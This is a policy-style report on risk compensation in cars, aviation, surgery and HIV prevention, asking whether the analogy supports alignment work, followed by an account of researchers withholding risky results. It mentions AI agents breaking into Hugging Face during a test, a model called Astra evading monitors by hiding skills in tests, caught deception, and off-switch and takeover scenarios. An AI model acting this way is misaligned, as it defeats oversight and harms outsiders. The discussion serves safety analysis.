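Between 1966 and 2023, US road deaths per mile driven fell by 77%, but Americans drove about three and a half times as far, so total deaths fell by only 20%. At the 1966 rate, about 179,000 people would have died in 2023 (own calculation). Nobody can say how much of the extra driving happened because cars were safer. Higher incomes, more people and new roads would have increased driving anyway.

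Safety regulation doesn't deserve all the credit either, since the steepest fall in the table came before the federal rules. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* estimates that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. For features such as seat belts, Kahane took the crashes that happened and estimated how many more people would have died in them without the feature, so the estimate can't show whether the feature made crashes more common.

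Car occupants have also fared better than people outside the car. US pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022. Researchers have suggested larger vehicles, phones and poor lighting as causes, and nobody has shown that offsetting contributed.

### Flying without seeing the ground

Early pilots had to see the horizon to keep level. In cloud, the inner ear gives misleading signals, so a pilot can feel level while the aircraft is turning and descending. In a 1954 experiment at the University of Illinois, 20 pilots with no instrument training flew in simulated cloud. All 20 lost control, after an average of 178 seconds. The researchers then taught the pilots a simple way to turn back using instruments, and the pilots nearly always managed it.

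The solution dates from 1929, when the US Army pilot James Doolittle took off, flew a short circuit and landed with his cockpit covered. He relied on a gyroscope that showed the horizon, another that showed direction, a sensitive altimeter and a radio beam. Instruments like these allowed airlines to keep a timetable in weather that would have grounded or killed earlier pilots. Like Schumpeter's brakes, they are a clear example of a safety device that increases use.

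Some private pilots probably took more risk after their aircraft got better instruments. In the early 2000s, makers of light aircraft replaced dials with computer screens, which show the aircraft's position and the weather more clearly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2010), in *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft*, compared about 5,500 aircraft with screens to about 2,800 similar ones with dials. Their total accident rates in 2006 and 2007 were almost the same, but aircraft with screens had 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.43 for those with dials.

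The aircraft with screens flew longer trips and spent more time flying on instruments, while many of those with dials belonged to flying schools. Better equipment may have tempted pilots into worse weather, or people who already planned such trips may have bought the better equipment. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and the board also blamed pilots' lack of training in using the new displays.

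### Crossing oceans on two engines

For decades, a US rule kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. The rule dated from 1953, when piston engines failed often. It forced twin-engine airliners to take long detours over the North Atlantic, so airlines used aircraft with three or four engines there.

Jet engines turned out to be far more reliable, and in 1985 the US regulator began to allow flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. It extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. An airline had to provide evidence to qualify for each limit. The engines had to have fewer than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 hours of running for 120 minutes and fewer than about 0.02 for 180 minutes, and the airline had to show that its maintenance and crew training were good enough.

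A calculation shows why regulators accepted this. On a seven-hour crossing, two engines run for 14 hours between them. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, one of them will stop on about one flight in 3,600. The other then has about a one in 17,000 chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion. If the failures are independent, both engines stop on about one crossing in 60 million (own calculation).

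The weak point is the assumption that engines fail independently. In August 2001 an Air Transat A330 with 306 people on board lost both engines over the Atlantic because a fuel leak had emptied its tanks. The crew glided the plane to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone survived. To guard against shared causes, the rules require airlines not to let the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit.

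Regulators deliberately gave up some of the safety gained from more reliable engines to allow longer and cheaper routes, and twin-engine airliners now make most Atlantic crossings. Regulators measured in advance how much of the gain this would offset, and capped it. No twin-engine airliner on these routes is known to have crashed because its two engines failed independently.

### Learning from other airlines' mistakes

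On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US aviation regulator responded with a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received about two million reports.

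Investigators of actual crashes follow a similar principle. Under the international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators publish what they find, so an airline can learn from a competitor's crash.

The effect of sharing information is hard to isolate because engines, radar and training improved at the same time. The best evidence probably comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which US airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators formed in 1997. They pooled their data, chose the most common causes of fatal crashes and agreed on remedies, aiming to cut the risk of death by 80% in ten years. The team reported a fall of 83%, but there was no control group and risk was already falling, so its remedies can't be credited with the whole improvement.

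Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, found that a passenger's chance of dying on airlines around the world fell from one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Over roughly the same time, the number of passengers grew more than fourteenfold, from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. Those figures imply that deaths fell from about 890 a year to about 330 (own calculation).

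### Surgery after ether

Before anaesthesia, surgeons operated rarely and fast. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston recorded 333 operations between 1821 and 1846, about one a month. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient there while a surgeon removed a growth from the patient's neck. With ether, people who would once have refused an operation agreed to it, and surgeons could take their time.

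Anaesthesia also brought its own risk. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old from the north-east of England, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform to have a toenail removed. Anaesthesia did not prevent infection, which kept killing patients who had survived the operation itself.

Joseph Lister began treating wounds with carbolic acid in Glasgow in 1865 and published his results for amputations in 1870. Before he introduced the method, 16 of 35 patients died (46%), compared with 6 of 40 afterwards (15%). Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but Lister compared patients from different years, and the later ones may have been healthier or less seriously injured.

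Surgeons then began attempting operations they had not dared to perform before. Theodor Billroth removed part of a patient's stomach in 1881, and she survived the operation. The Swiss surgeon Theodor Kocher routinely removed enlarged thyroid glands, which many earlier surgeons had thought too deadly to attempt. About 13% of his first 101 patients died. By the end of his career he had operated on some 5,000, and the death rate was below 1%.

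As more of Kocher's patients survived thyroid surgery, a harm that nobody had foreseen became visible. In 1883 he re-examined 18 patients who had lost the whole thyroid, and 16 had become slow, swollen and mentally dulled. Doctors did not yet know that the body needs the thyroid, because most earlier patients had died or avoided the operation, and few had lived long enough without the gland to show the effects. Kocher stopped removing the whole gland unless the patient had cancer.

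The figures for later decades are better. Bainbridge and colleagues (2012), in *The Lancet*, combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. Deaths caused by the anaesthetic alone fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Deaths from any cause during or soon after surgery fell by almost 90%, from about 10,600 per million to about 1,200, even though patients in the later studies were sicker to begin with. Surgeons had used some of the added safety to treat people their predecessors would have turned away.

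A ninefold fall in the death rate leaves the number of deaths unchanged if surgeons operate nine times as often. Surgeons performed about 313 million operations worldwide in 2012, and Nepogodiev and colleagues (2019) estimate that 4.2 million people die within 30 days of surgery each year. That total is a poor measure of harm because many of these patients would have died sooner without an operation, and it leaves out everyone whom surgery saved.

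### A pill that prevents HIV

Offsetting in medicine is easiest to study when a treatment protects healthy people from the results of their own choices. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Critics feared that people on PrEP would stop using condoms, and that HIV or other infections would spread.

The first large trial of PrEP could not show whether people take more risks when they feel protected. Grant and colleagues (2010) gave PrEP or a dummy pill to 2,499 men and transgender women who have sex with men. PrEP reduced HIV infections by 44%, and participants did not take more sexual risks. But none of them knew which pill they were taking, so they had little reason to feel protected.

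McCormack and colleagues (2016) therefore told people what they were getting. In the PROUD trial, 544 men in England received PrEP either at once or after a year. During that year, 3 men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second, a reduction of 86% once the researchers allowed for time at risk. Some men probably took more risk. In the first group, 21% reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% in the second. Other sexually transmitted infections were also slightly more common in the first group, at 57% compared with 50%, but this difference could have been due to chance.

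Outside trials, the change looks larger. Holt and colleagues (2018) surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney and found that as PrEP use rose from 2% to 24%, the share who always used condoms with casual partners fell from 46% to 31%. Traeger and colleagues (2019) followed PrEP users in the state of Victoria and found that diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections rose by 41% after they joined the programme. But PrEP users have to take regular tests, and more testing finds more infections. After adjusting for this, the researchers found an increase of 12%.

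After New South Wales quickly gave PrEP to 3,700 men at high risk of HIV, new HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men in the state fell by 25%, from 295 in the year before to 221 in the year after (Grulich et al., 2018). Men who used condoms less while on PrEP lost some protection against gonorrhoea, syphilis and chlamydia, which antibiotics can usually cure, but this did not cancel PrEP's protection against HIV.

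## Does the comparison with those products hold for AI?

The comparison holds fairly well for faults that customers notice in today's AI systems, but badly for a system that could resist correction or cause an irreversible disaster. It also tends to leave out many critics' main worry, that powerful AI will arrive too soon.

### The argument and the people who have made it

Applied to withdrawal, the argument runs as follows:

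1. Brakes and seat belts made cars safer, and they also helped cars to go faster or spread.
2. Nobody concludes that engineers should have refused to design them.
3. Alignment work does for AI what brakes and seat belts did for cars.
4. So nobody should refuse to do alignment work on the grounds that it helps AI to spread.

The second step is right about cars, where offsetting behaviour usually cancelled only part of the protection. But hardly anyone thought the world needed more time to prepare before people drove more. People who think this about AI see its faster spread as a harm in itself, which the designers of seat belts never had to consider.

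The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* comes closest to stating the argument in this form. It says that people shouldn't oppose AI safety, "done right", any more than they should oppose seat belts, fire alarms or drug trials. It addresses technology enthusiasts who see safety as an obstacle, so it doesn't answer a researcher who fears that safety work will bring AI too quickly.

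Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, noted on a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and sees no need to add that they don't fall down. He asked whether AI researchers could come to define their field the same way. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's work on safe and robust AI, took a similar view. *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) explains it by saying that nobody leaves a bridge's safety to a few "bridge not falling down engineers". If Kohli is right, alignment is part of building AI competently, not a separate activity that a worried researcher could give up.

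According to USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, a quarter of iron truss railway bridges failed in the 1800s. Engineers then studied the failures, added spare supports and designed structures to bear three to six times the calculated load. Russell's civil engineer works in a profession that has already learned these lessons, while AI developers are at a much earlier stage.

*Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) transcribes an interview in which Paul Christiano accepted part of Kohli's view, agreeing that getting AI to do what people want is closely tied to making it more capable. But he distinguished failures that stop a product making money from failures that could ruin humanity's long-term future. Developers will try to fix a model that misunderstands its users, because it is a poor product, but a model that understands exactly what people want and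 isn't trying to help them get it might sell very well for a while. The bridge comparison covers the first fault but not the second, which is more dangerous.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers to compare AI with jet engines. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him likening worry about superhuman AI to worry about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built a turbojet. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that decades of careful engineering made airliners safe, and that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system to make safe. His argument favours doing safety work alongside development, but offers little support for the early theoretical work that Nate Soares values most. LeCun also regards language models as an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level AI, so he would not treat today's chatbots as early turbojets. Researchers who find deception in those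 chatbots have some reason to disagree.

The blogger Scott Alexander questions the aircraft comparison in his 2022 essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast as *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22*). He calls it "superficially plausible" that building AI and aligning it might be complementary, like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. But he points out that many safety researchers think unaligned AI could end the world, and that the best hope is to delay it until someone knows how to align it. Helping to build it looks like the opposite of that plan.

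Alexander compares AI to oil instead. Environmental activists don't think of themselves as the safety wing of the oil industry, yet AI safety researchers often work inside the companies whose products they fear. His comparison fits campaigners better than alignment researchers, who are more like engineers preventing oil spills. Those engineers do good, but most of oil's damage to the climate comes from oil that reaches customers safely. Michael Nielsen's objection to alignment is similar, because he fears what people will do with AI that works as its owners intend.

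### Seat belts, brakes and engines

Safety features differ in how much they contribute to performance, and so in what would happen if engineers refused to supply them.

| What the feature does | Example | Closest AI work | Likely effect of refusing to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects people without improving performance | Seat belts | Dangerous-capability testing; audits that use interpretability | More harm, with little delay |
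| Makes higher performance acceptable | Brakes | Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Slower or narrower use |
| Is itself part of performance | Reliable engines | Most RLHF | A much worse product |

Most RLHF is like work on engine reliability. People use a chatbot to get answers, so a model that ignores the question doesn't work, like an engine that stops in flight. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says that models trained to follow instructions are much less toxic than their predecessors, and that many companies were moving to them because of this progress. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is more like fitting brakes. It adds no capabilities, but it can make a company willing to release a model that has dangerous ones.

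Interpretability is harder to classify. Russell told CNN (2023) that, to a first approximation, nobody knew how large language models work. An audit that looks inside a model can reveal a danger without making the model any better, so for now interpretability is mostly like a seat belt. More powerful tools might act as brakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, in large part because nobody can foresee how a complex, less intelligible model will behave. Interpretability that solved this problem would open those uses to newer models, much as cockpit instruments let airlines fly in cloud. Goodfire plans to use interpretability in training,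 which would make it part of the engine, since it would help shape the model itself.

Dangerous-capability tests check, for example, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. They add nothing to what the model can do, so they resemble seat belts more than the other products. They are even more like crash tests, because neither kind of test protects anyone until someone acts on the result. Unlike a seat belt, testing can hold a product back, as it did with Astra. A good result can also help a company justify a release, just as engine records justified longer flights by twin-engine airliners. If developers train a model on the failures they find, as Kohli's team hoped to do, testing also improves the product.

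The comparison is therefore most reassuring about testing, which had little spillover to begin with. It is less useful for RLHF, because nobody was trying to delay aircraft and so had no such reason to refuse to make engines more reliable.

### Can people survive the failures and learn from them?

Engineers learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost their hands to radiation damage. The Roots of Progress says that learning from disasters was a reliable way to improve safety, and that its only problem was that people had to die first. In a note added to LeCun's interview, TIME's editors pointed out that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers.

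Today's AI mostly passes this test. OpenAI was able to tighten its security after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it later caught another model's deception before release. According to the NZ Herald, Russell fears it may take a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster to show people how much control matters. That would be terrible, but people could still learn from it.

Christiano worries that once people have handed over a great deal of work to many AI systems, a new kind of situation might make those systems fail catastrophically. He thinks this could be "really unrecoverably bad". Ordinary training only shows how the systems behave in the kinds of situation that developers have tried. Developers can search in advance for situations that would cause such failures, but he warns that the search will never cover everything.

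Even a small risk of this kind adds up. If each new generation of AI had a 5% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of getting through ten generations without one would be about 60% (own calculation). An airline with the same risk of a crash would learn from the first crash and make later flights safer.

### Do regulators require the safeguards?

The law doesn't let a carmaker stop fitting seat belts just because a rival is close behind. Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause for much the same reason, and OpenAI held back Astra under its own policy, not on a regulator's order. A safety researcher at one AI company therefore can't count on competitors to adopt a new safeguard.

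Regulators have more control over how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that aviation authorities hold AI to existing safety standards, and that the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices whether or not they contain AI. They think safety has largely decided which self-driving car companies succeeded. Cruise expanded aggressively, had a worse safety record than its cautious rival Waymo, and fell behind after it lost its licence. American state legislators also introduced about 700 bills on AI in 2024 and passed dozens.

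Cars would have failed this test for much of their history. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of motoring, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Volvo fitted seat belts years before the US government required them. Regulators can only require a safeguard that someone has already designed, so when regulation is weak, it makes more sense to keep designing safeguards and also campaign for rules than to stop designing them.

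### Who bears the risk?

Drivers have a strong reason to want good brakes, because they are in the car. Buyers of AI products sometimes have the same incentive. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell imagines a household robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the family's cat. One or two such incidents would stop people buying the robots, so he sees a "huge economic incentive" to teach them human values.

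Narayanan and Kapoor extend this reasoning to countries. They expect accidents from careless use of AI to hurt mainly the country that allows such use, as with nuclear power, where local fears produced a powerful backlash. But they also discuss social media, where it is very hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Social media companies have had less reason to be careful, and regulators have acted slowly.

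Frontier AI can harm people who never bought or used it. One test led OpenAI's agents to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not taking part in the test. In a global catastrophe, nearly all the victims would be outsiders. Cars pose a milder version of this problem, since a driver who feels safer may put pedestrians at greater risk.

A driver who uses better brakes to go faster risks their own life as well as other people's, but if an AI company responds to better alignment by releasing a more dangerous model sooner, most of the risk falls on other people. The seat-belt evidence is therefore a poor guide to how much of the added protection AI companies will offset by taking more risk.

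### Can the product work against its safeguards?

Unlike a car fitted with seat belts, an AI system might try to disable its own safety measures. Russell acknowledges this limit to his comparison on the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 40*, where he says that bridges don't think or take part in a democracy, while some AI systems may be starting to.

His slides give a simple example. A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its own off-switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Russell's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what its owner really wants. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the owner and a 40% chance of costing 10:

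- If it acts and prevents the owner from stopping it, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it leaves the off-switch alone, the owner will stop the action only if it is harmful. It then expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

In my example, the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. But this depends on the owner judging correctly and the robot staying uncertain about whether its action is good. A robot that was certain would gain nothing from the switch, and would have a reason to disable it if the owner sometimes pressed it by mistake.

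Existing models already show some of the relevant abilities. When researchers told Astra to evade their monitors, it could hide its skill in tests without being detected. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models sometimes deceive people, but call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that developers have the advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. That advantage depends on how good interpretability becomes, which is a reason to continue researching it.

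Unlike a car, an AI system can defeat its safeguards. That makes safety research more necessary, so it doesn't favour withdrawing from all alignment work. But it also makes false confidence more dangerous. A safeguard that only appears to work could make people feel safer than they are, as painted crossings did for pedestrians on busy roads.

### Does safety knowledge speed up the product itself?

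Research on seat belts doesn't help anyone build a faster engine. In AI, safety and capabilities research aren't so clearly separate, as RLHF showed. Christiano thinks making the average AI product work better is "roughly a wash" for the long-term future, because it helps solve the dangerous problems but also brings them closer.

AI can also help build its successors. An alignment method that makes an AI agent more dependable may also make it a better AI researcher, whereas better brakes didn't speed up the design of the next car. This difference will grow if AI agents take over more of the research.

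Conjecture says that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard faster public progress towards it as obviously bad, and should demand exceptional evidence before causing any. Nobody had to apply such a strict standard to seat belts, so the comparison with cars fails on this point. But the standard doesn't settle how much an alignment project may speed up AI in return for making it safer. The project can still be worth doing if the spillover is as small as Christiano estimates, but if it is much larger, the comparison with seat belts doesn't justify the project.

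### If AI is a normal technology, and if the first failure is the last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, while people and institutions stay in control. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. Similarly, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could extend their tests only as far as safety allowed.

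On this view the comparison holds well, because failures appear early and are small, so regulators can respond and engineers can improve the next version. Narayanan and Kapoor say that alignment has been "instrumental" in making language models commercial products, and unlike Nielsen they don't mean this as a criticism. But they also expect less from alignment. A model asked for a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is for advertising or for stealing a password, so they would put the main defences against misuse elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. They see alignment research as harmless and useful, but not as the field's most important task.

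The Hugging Face break-in counts against part of their view. They expect most of AI's risks to come from its use in the world rather than its development, yet OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test. But the attack also partly fits their view, because people noticed it and recovered.

The opposite view, which LeCun attributes to MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a superintelligent system with a slight flaw could take control as soon as someone turned it on. LeCun answers that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand people without testing it. His answer works if tests reveal how the system will behave once it is powerful. If the system can recognise a test, or if no test can reproduce the dangerous situation, then its first real use puts everyone at risk, and nobody could use a failure to improve the next design.

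The comparison fails on this view, but someone still has to do the engineering. If humanity could make a flight only once, the passengers would want engineers to work on the aircraft for as long as possible before take-off. They would have reason to object to an engineer who fixed the obvious faults if that led the owner to leave early with a hidden one. Wei Dai has this worry about work on legible problems.

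Christiano's position lies between the two. He thought there was a reasonably good chance that everything would turn out fine without special effort, but also a chance in the tens of percent that people would get alignment wrong and lose most of the future's value. He therefore advised people who care about the long term to be "fussy" about which problems they work on, and to favour those that companies don't need to solve to sell their products.

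## What has happened when researchers held back?

Researchers have stopped risky work for months or years when few people could do it or a funder refused to pay for it. Biologists did this with gene splicing in 1974 and with flu viruses in 2012. AI researchers have less experience of restraint. MIRI kept most of its results private for about five years or longer, but its main project failed, so nobody can tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm. In 2026 AI companies paused some of their own work, for a few weeks in the best-documented cases.

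### MIRI's closed research

MIRI announced in November 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares (2018) explains in *2018 Update* that a result would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered a new programme that sought an alternative to today's neural networks as a foundation for AI, one that people could understand and direct from the start.

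Soares thought nobody could predict whether such research would also help capabilities. MIRI's insights might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, such as 1.414 and 1.415 for the square root of 2. This shows how large the error could be but never makes a calculation faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread insights like that as widely as possible. They might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. An insight of that kind could help capabilities researchers years later, in ways its discoverer never imagined. Since Soares couldn't tell in advance which kind an insight would be, he favoured withholding results, possibly for a very long time.

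Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. Some of MIRI's staff had noticed that they were avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

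Soares expected substantial drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get outside criticism, and it would do less to help other alignment researchers.

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy. The fundraising problem had not materialised. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020 (this report's calculation), spent a little over $7.4 million and chose not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. But more than two thirds of the money it received came from one large funder, Open Philanthropy, which could ask questions in private, so a group that relies on small donors might do worse.

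The failure of MIRI's research makes its secrecy policy hard to judge. MIRI was guarding against a danger that would arise mainly if the research succeeded, so the failed work probably contained little that needed to be kept secret. Secrecy could still have done harm by keeping away critics who might have spotted the problems sooner.

### Who said that MIRI was too cautious?

Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, later said that its staff should have shared more. He describes his year there in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, an online dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023). Soares mentored his small team of mostly junior researchers. Kwa was criticising how that team handled secrets four years after MIRI's secrecy policy began, not the original decision to adopt it.

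The team could share its own ideas freely but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the project was meant to teach them his way of thinking, they could hardly tell which ideas were whose. Sharing anything would have required a long conversation about where each part came from, which Kwa says strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team because he thought they were too close to capabilities insights.

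When the team finally discussed its work with Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher at another organisation, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. This is the best evidence in this case that secrecy wasted researchers' time. Kwa thinks a team like his should work in the open until it starts producing impressive results and only then go private, because a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once. The team would then get criticism when it most needs it. But an idea that looks unimpressive at first may matter later, which is what Soares feared about insights like probability theory.

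Kwa's teammate Jeremy Gillen disagreed with him and found the rules "basically reasonable". Gillen thought the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and that poor communication with Soares had roughly halved its speed. Kwa was not sure the project would have succeeded even with full access to Soares's ideas. The team was also inexperienced and working on an unusually vague problem, so secrecy was at most one of several causes of the failure.

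Holding back has also affected other alignment researchers. People avoid discussing detailed models of how AGI might work for fear of helping capabilities, and *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* says that this "massively hampers" discussion of how to align it. Alignment researchers may then disagree for years because they have different kinds of AGI in mind.

MIRI's secrecy rule was still in force in October 2023, according to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI ranked policy and communications above research, partly because it had become more hopeful about governments, though it planned to continue some technical work. The update does not say whether the secrecy rule remained in force.

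### Deciding case by case

The H3 language model, whose designers drew on Anthropic's discovery of induction heads, helped start a debate about whether to publish interpretability research. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* recalls that alignment researchers on Twitter worried that interpretability had led to a capabilities advance. Their concern prompted a discussion between Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who then wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in 2023.

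Hobbhahn and Chan recommend *differential publishing*, in which researchers publish work widely if it has little potential to improve capabilities, and show riskier work only to a few trusted people and organisations at first. They expect a handful of decisions to account for most of the harm or benefit. A researcher who has published five minor results without trouble has therefore learned little about whether it is safe to publish a major one.

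Sharing a paper privately works only if the group of readers stays small. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of leaking the paper within a year. With five readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with 50 readers it is about 64%. But alignment researchers gain more from a paper when more of them can read it, so private sharing works best for results that only a few specialists can use.

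Hobbhahn and Chan asked several alignment researchers for their views on publishing. One would publish almost everything and thought the field had much bigger problems. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, cared more about which projects people choose, because work that would do harm if published is probably not worth doing. He told newcomers to stop worrying, since a beginner's first project is unlikely even to be good research, let alone a capabilities breakthrough. Stephen Casper also thought that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. He added that many methods for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse, and that publishing such methods may be especially valuable.

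Others proposed sharing results only within a limited group. Ideally, Soares would create a large interpretability community whose members shared results only with one another and promised not to use them to improve capabilities. Another contributor suggested that the field set up confidentiality agreements before anyone had a dangerous result to share. A commenter imagined a private archive where authors choose who can read their papers, but could not really picture it working. When someone asked for examples of groups that had tried such sharing, nobody in the discussion offered one.

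In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis offer more specific advice on choosing topics. They think studying what an AI values is much safer than studying how it plans, because a developer could use findings about its planning to improve that planning. They also consider tools that explain a model to people much safer than tools that explain it to another AI, which might use those tools to improve itself. They see little risk in very narrow work, such as Nanda's analysis of how one small network does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a 12-hour clock, in which 9 + 5 = 2).

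These distinctions are sensible but hard to apply. A method that can find a model's values among billions of numbers could probably find its plans too, and once people can read an explanation, they can usually paste it into another AI. Shovelain and Mckernon's example of spillover, DeepMind's Chinchilla study, is also a poor one for interpretability. DeepMind worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power by training many models and comparing their performance, not by looking inside them.

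They acknowledge that companies may continue interpretability research more recklessly if careful people leave. They suspect this effect is small because commercially minded researchers already vastly outnumber safety-minded ones. They add that safety-minded researchers could do a lot of good in other parts of safety research. But if careful researchers are a small minority, their departure would also do little to slow capabilities.

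Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, holds back an idea if other people will have to find it anyway. Paul Christiano used the same prediction to reach the opposite conclusion about RLHF, arguing that his team did little harm because others would soon have developed it. Both arguments can be right. If a discovery is coming anyway, publishing it early and withholding it both do limited harm, so the decision depends on how much alignment researchers could do with it in the meantime.

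Byrnes decides other cases by weighing their likely harms and benefits. He finds this stressful and says he will never know whether he decided correctly, but he still prefers it to a blanket rule. He also points out that outsiders can't tell whether MIRI was too cautious without knowing what it kept secret. Outsiders can't see Byrnes's unpublished ideas either, so his case-by-case approach is as hard to evaluate as MIRI's policy.

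### Biologists stop splicing genes

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. Within two years other scientists had found a way to cut and join DNA that many laboratories could use.

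Berg and ten colleagues (1974) published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists around the world to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Scientists could continue most other genetic research. The pause lasted about seven months, and Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed it.

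About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, spent more than a year breeding a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a laboratory. His strain let researchers resume experiments that the rules would otherwise have prevented, an early example of safety research speeding up the technology it was meant to make safe.

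The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from researchers who ignored them. The guidelines did not legally bind companies, though most said they would comply. The rules worked imperfectly. In early 1977 a San Francisco team trying to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier before NIH had certified it, then had to repeat the work with an approved one. A Harvard team took its experiments on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in England.

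The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake. But scientists did not know the risk at the time, and seven months were worth losing to find out how to proceed.

### The flu pauses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, changed H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, but critics feared that the research itself might cause one. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it in January 2013, after several governments had reviewed their rules.

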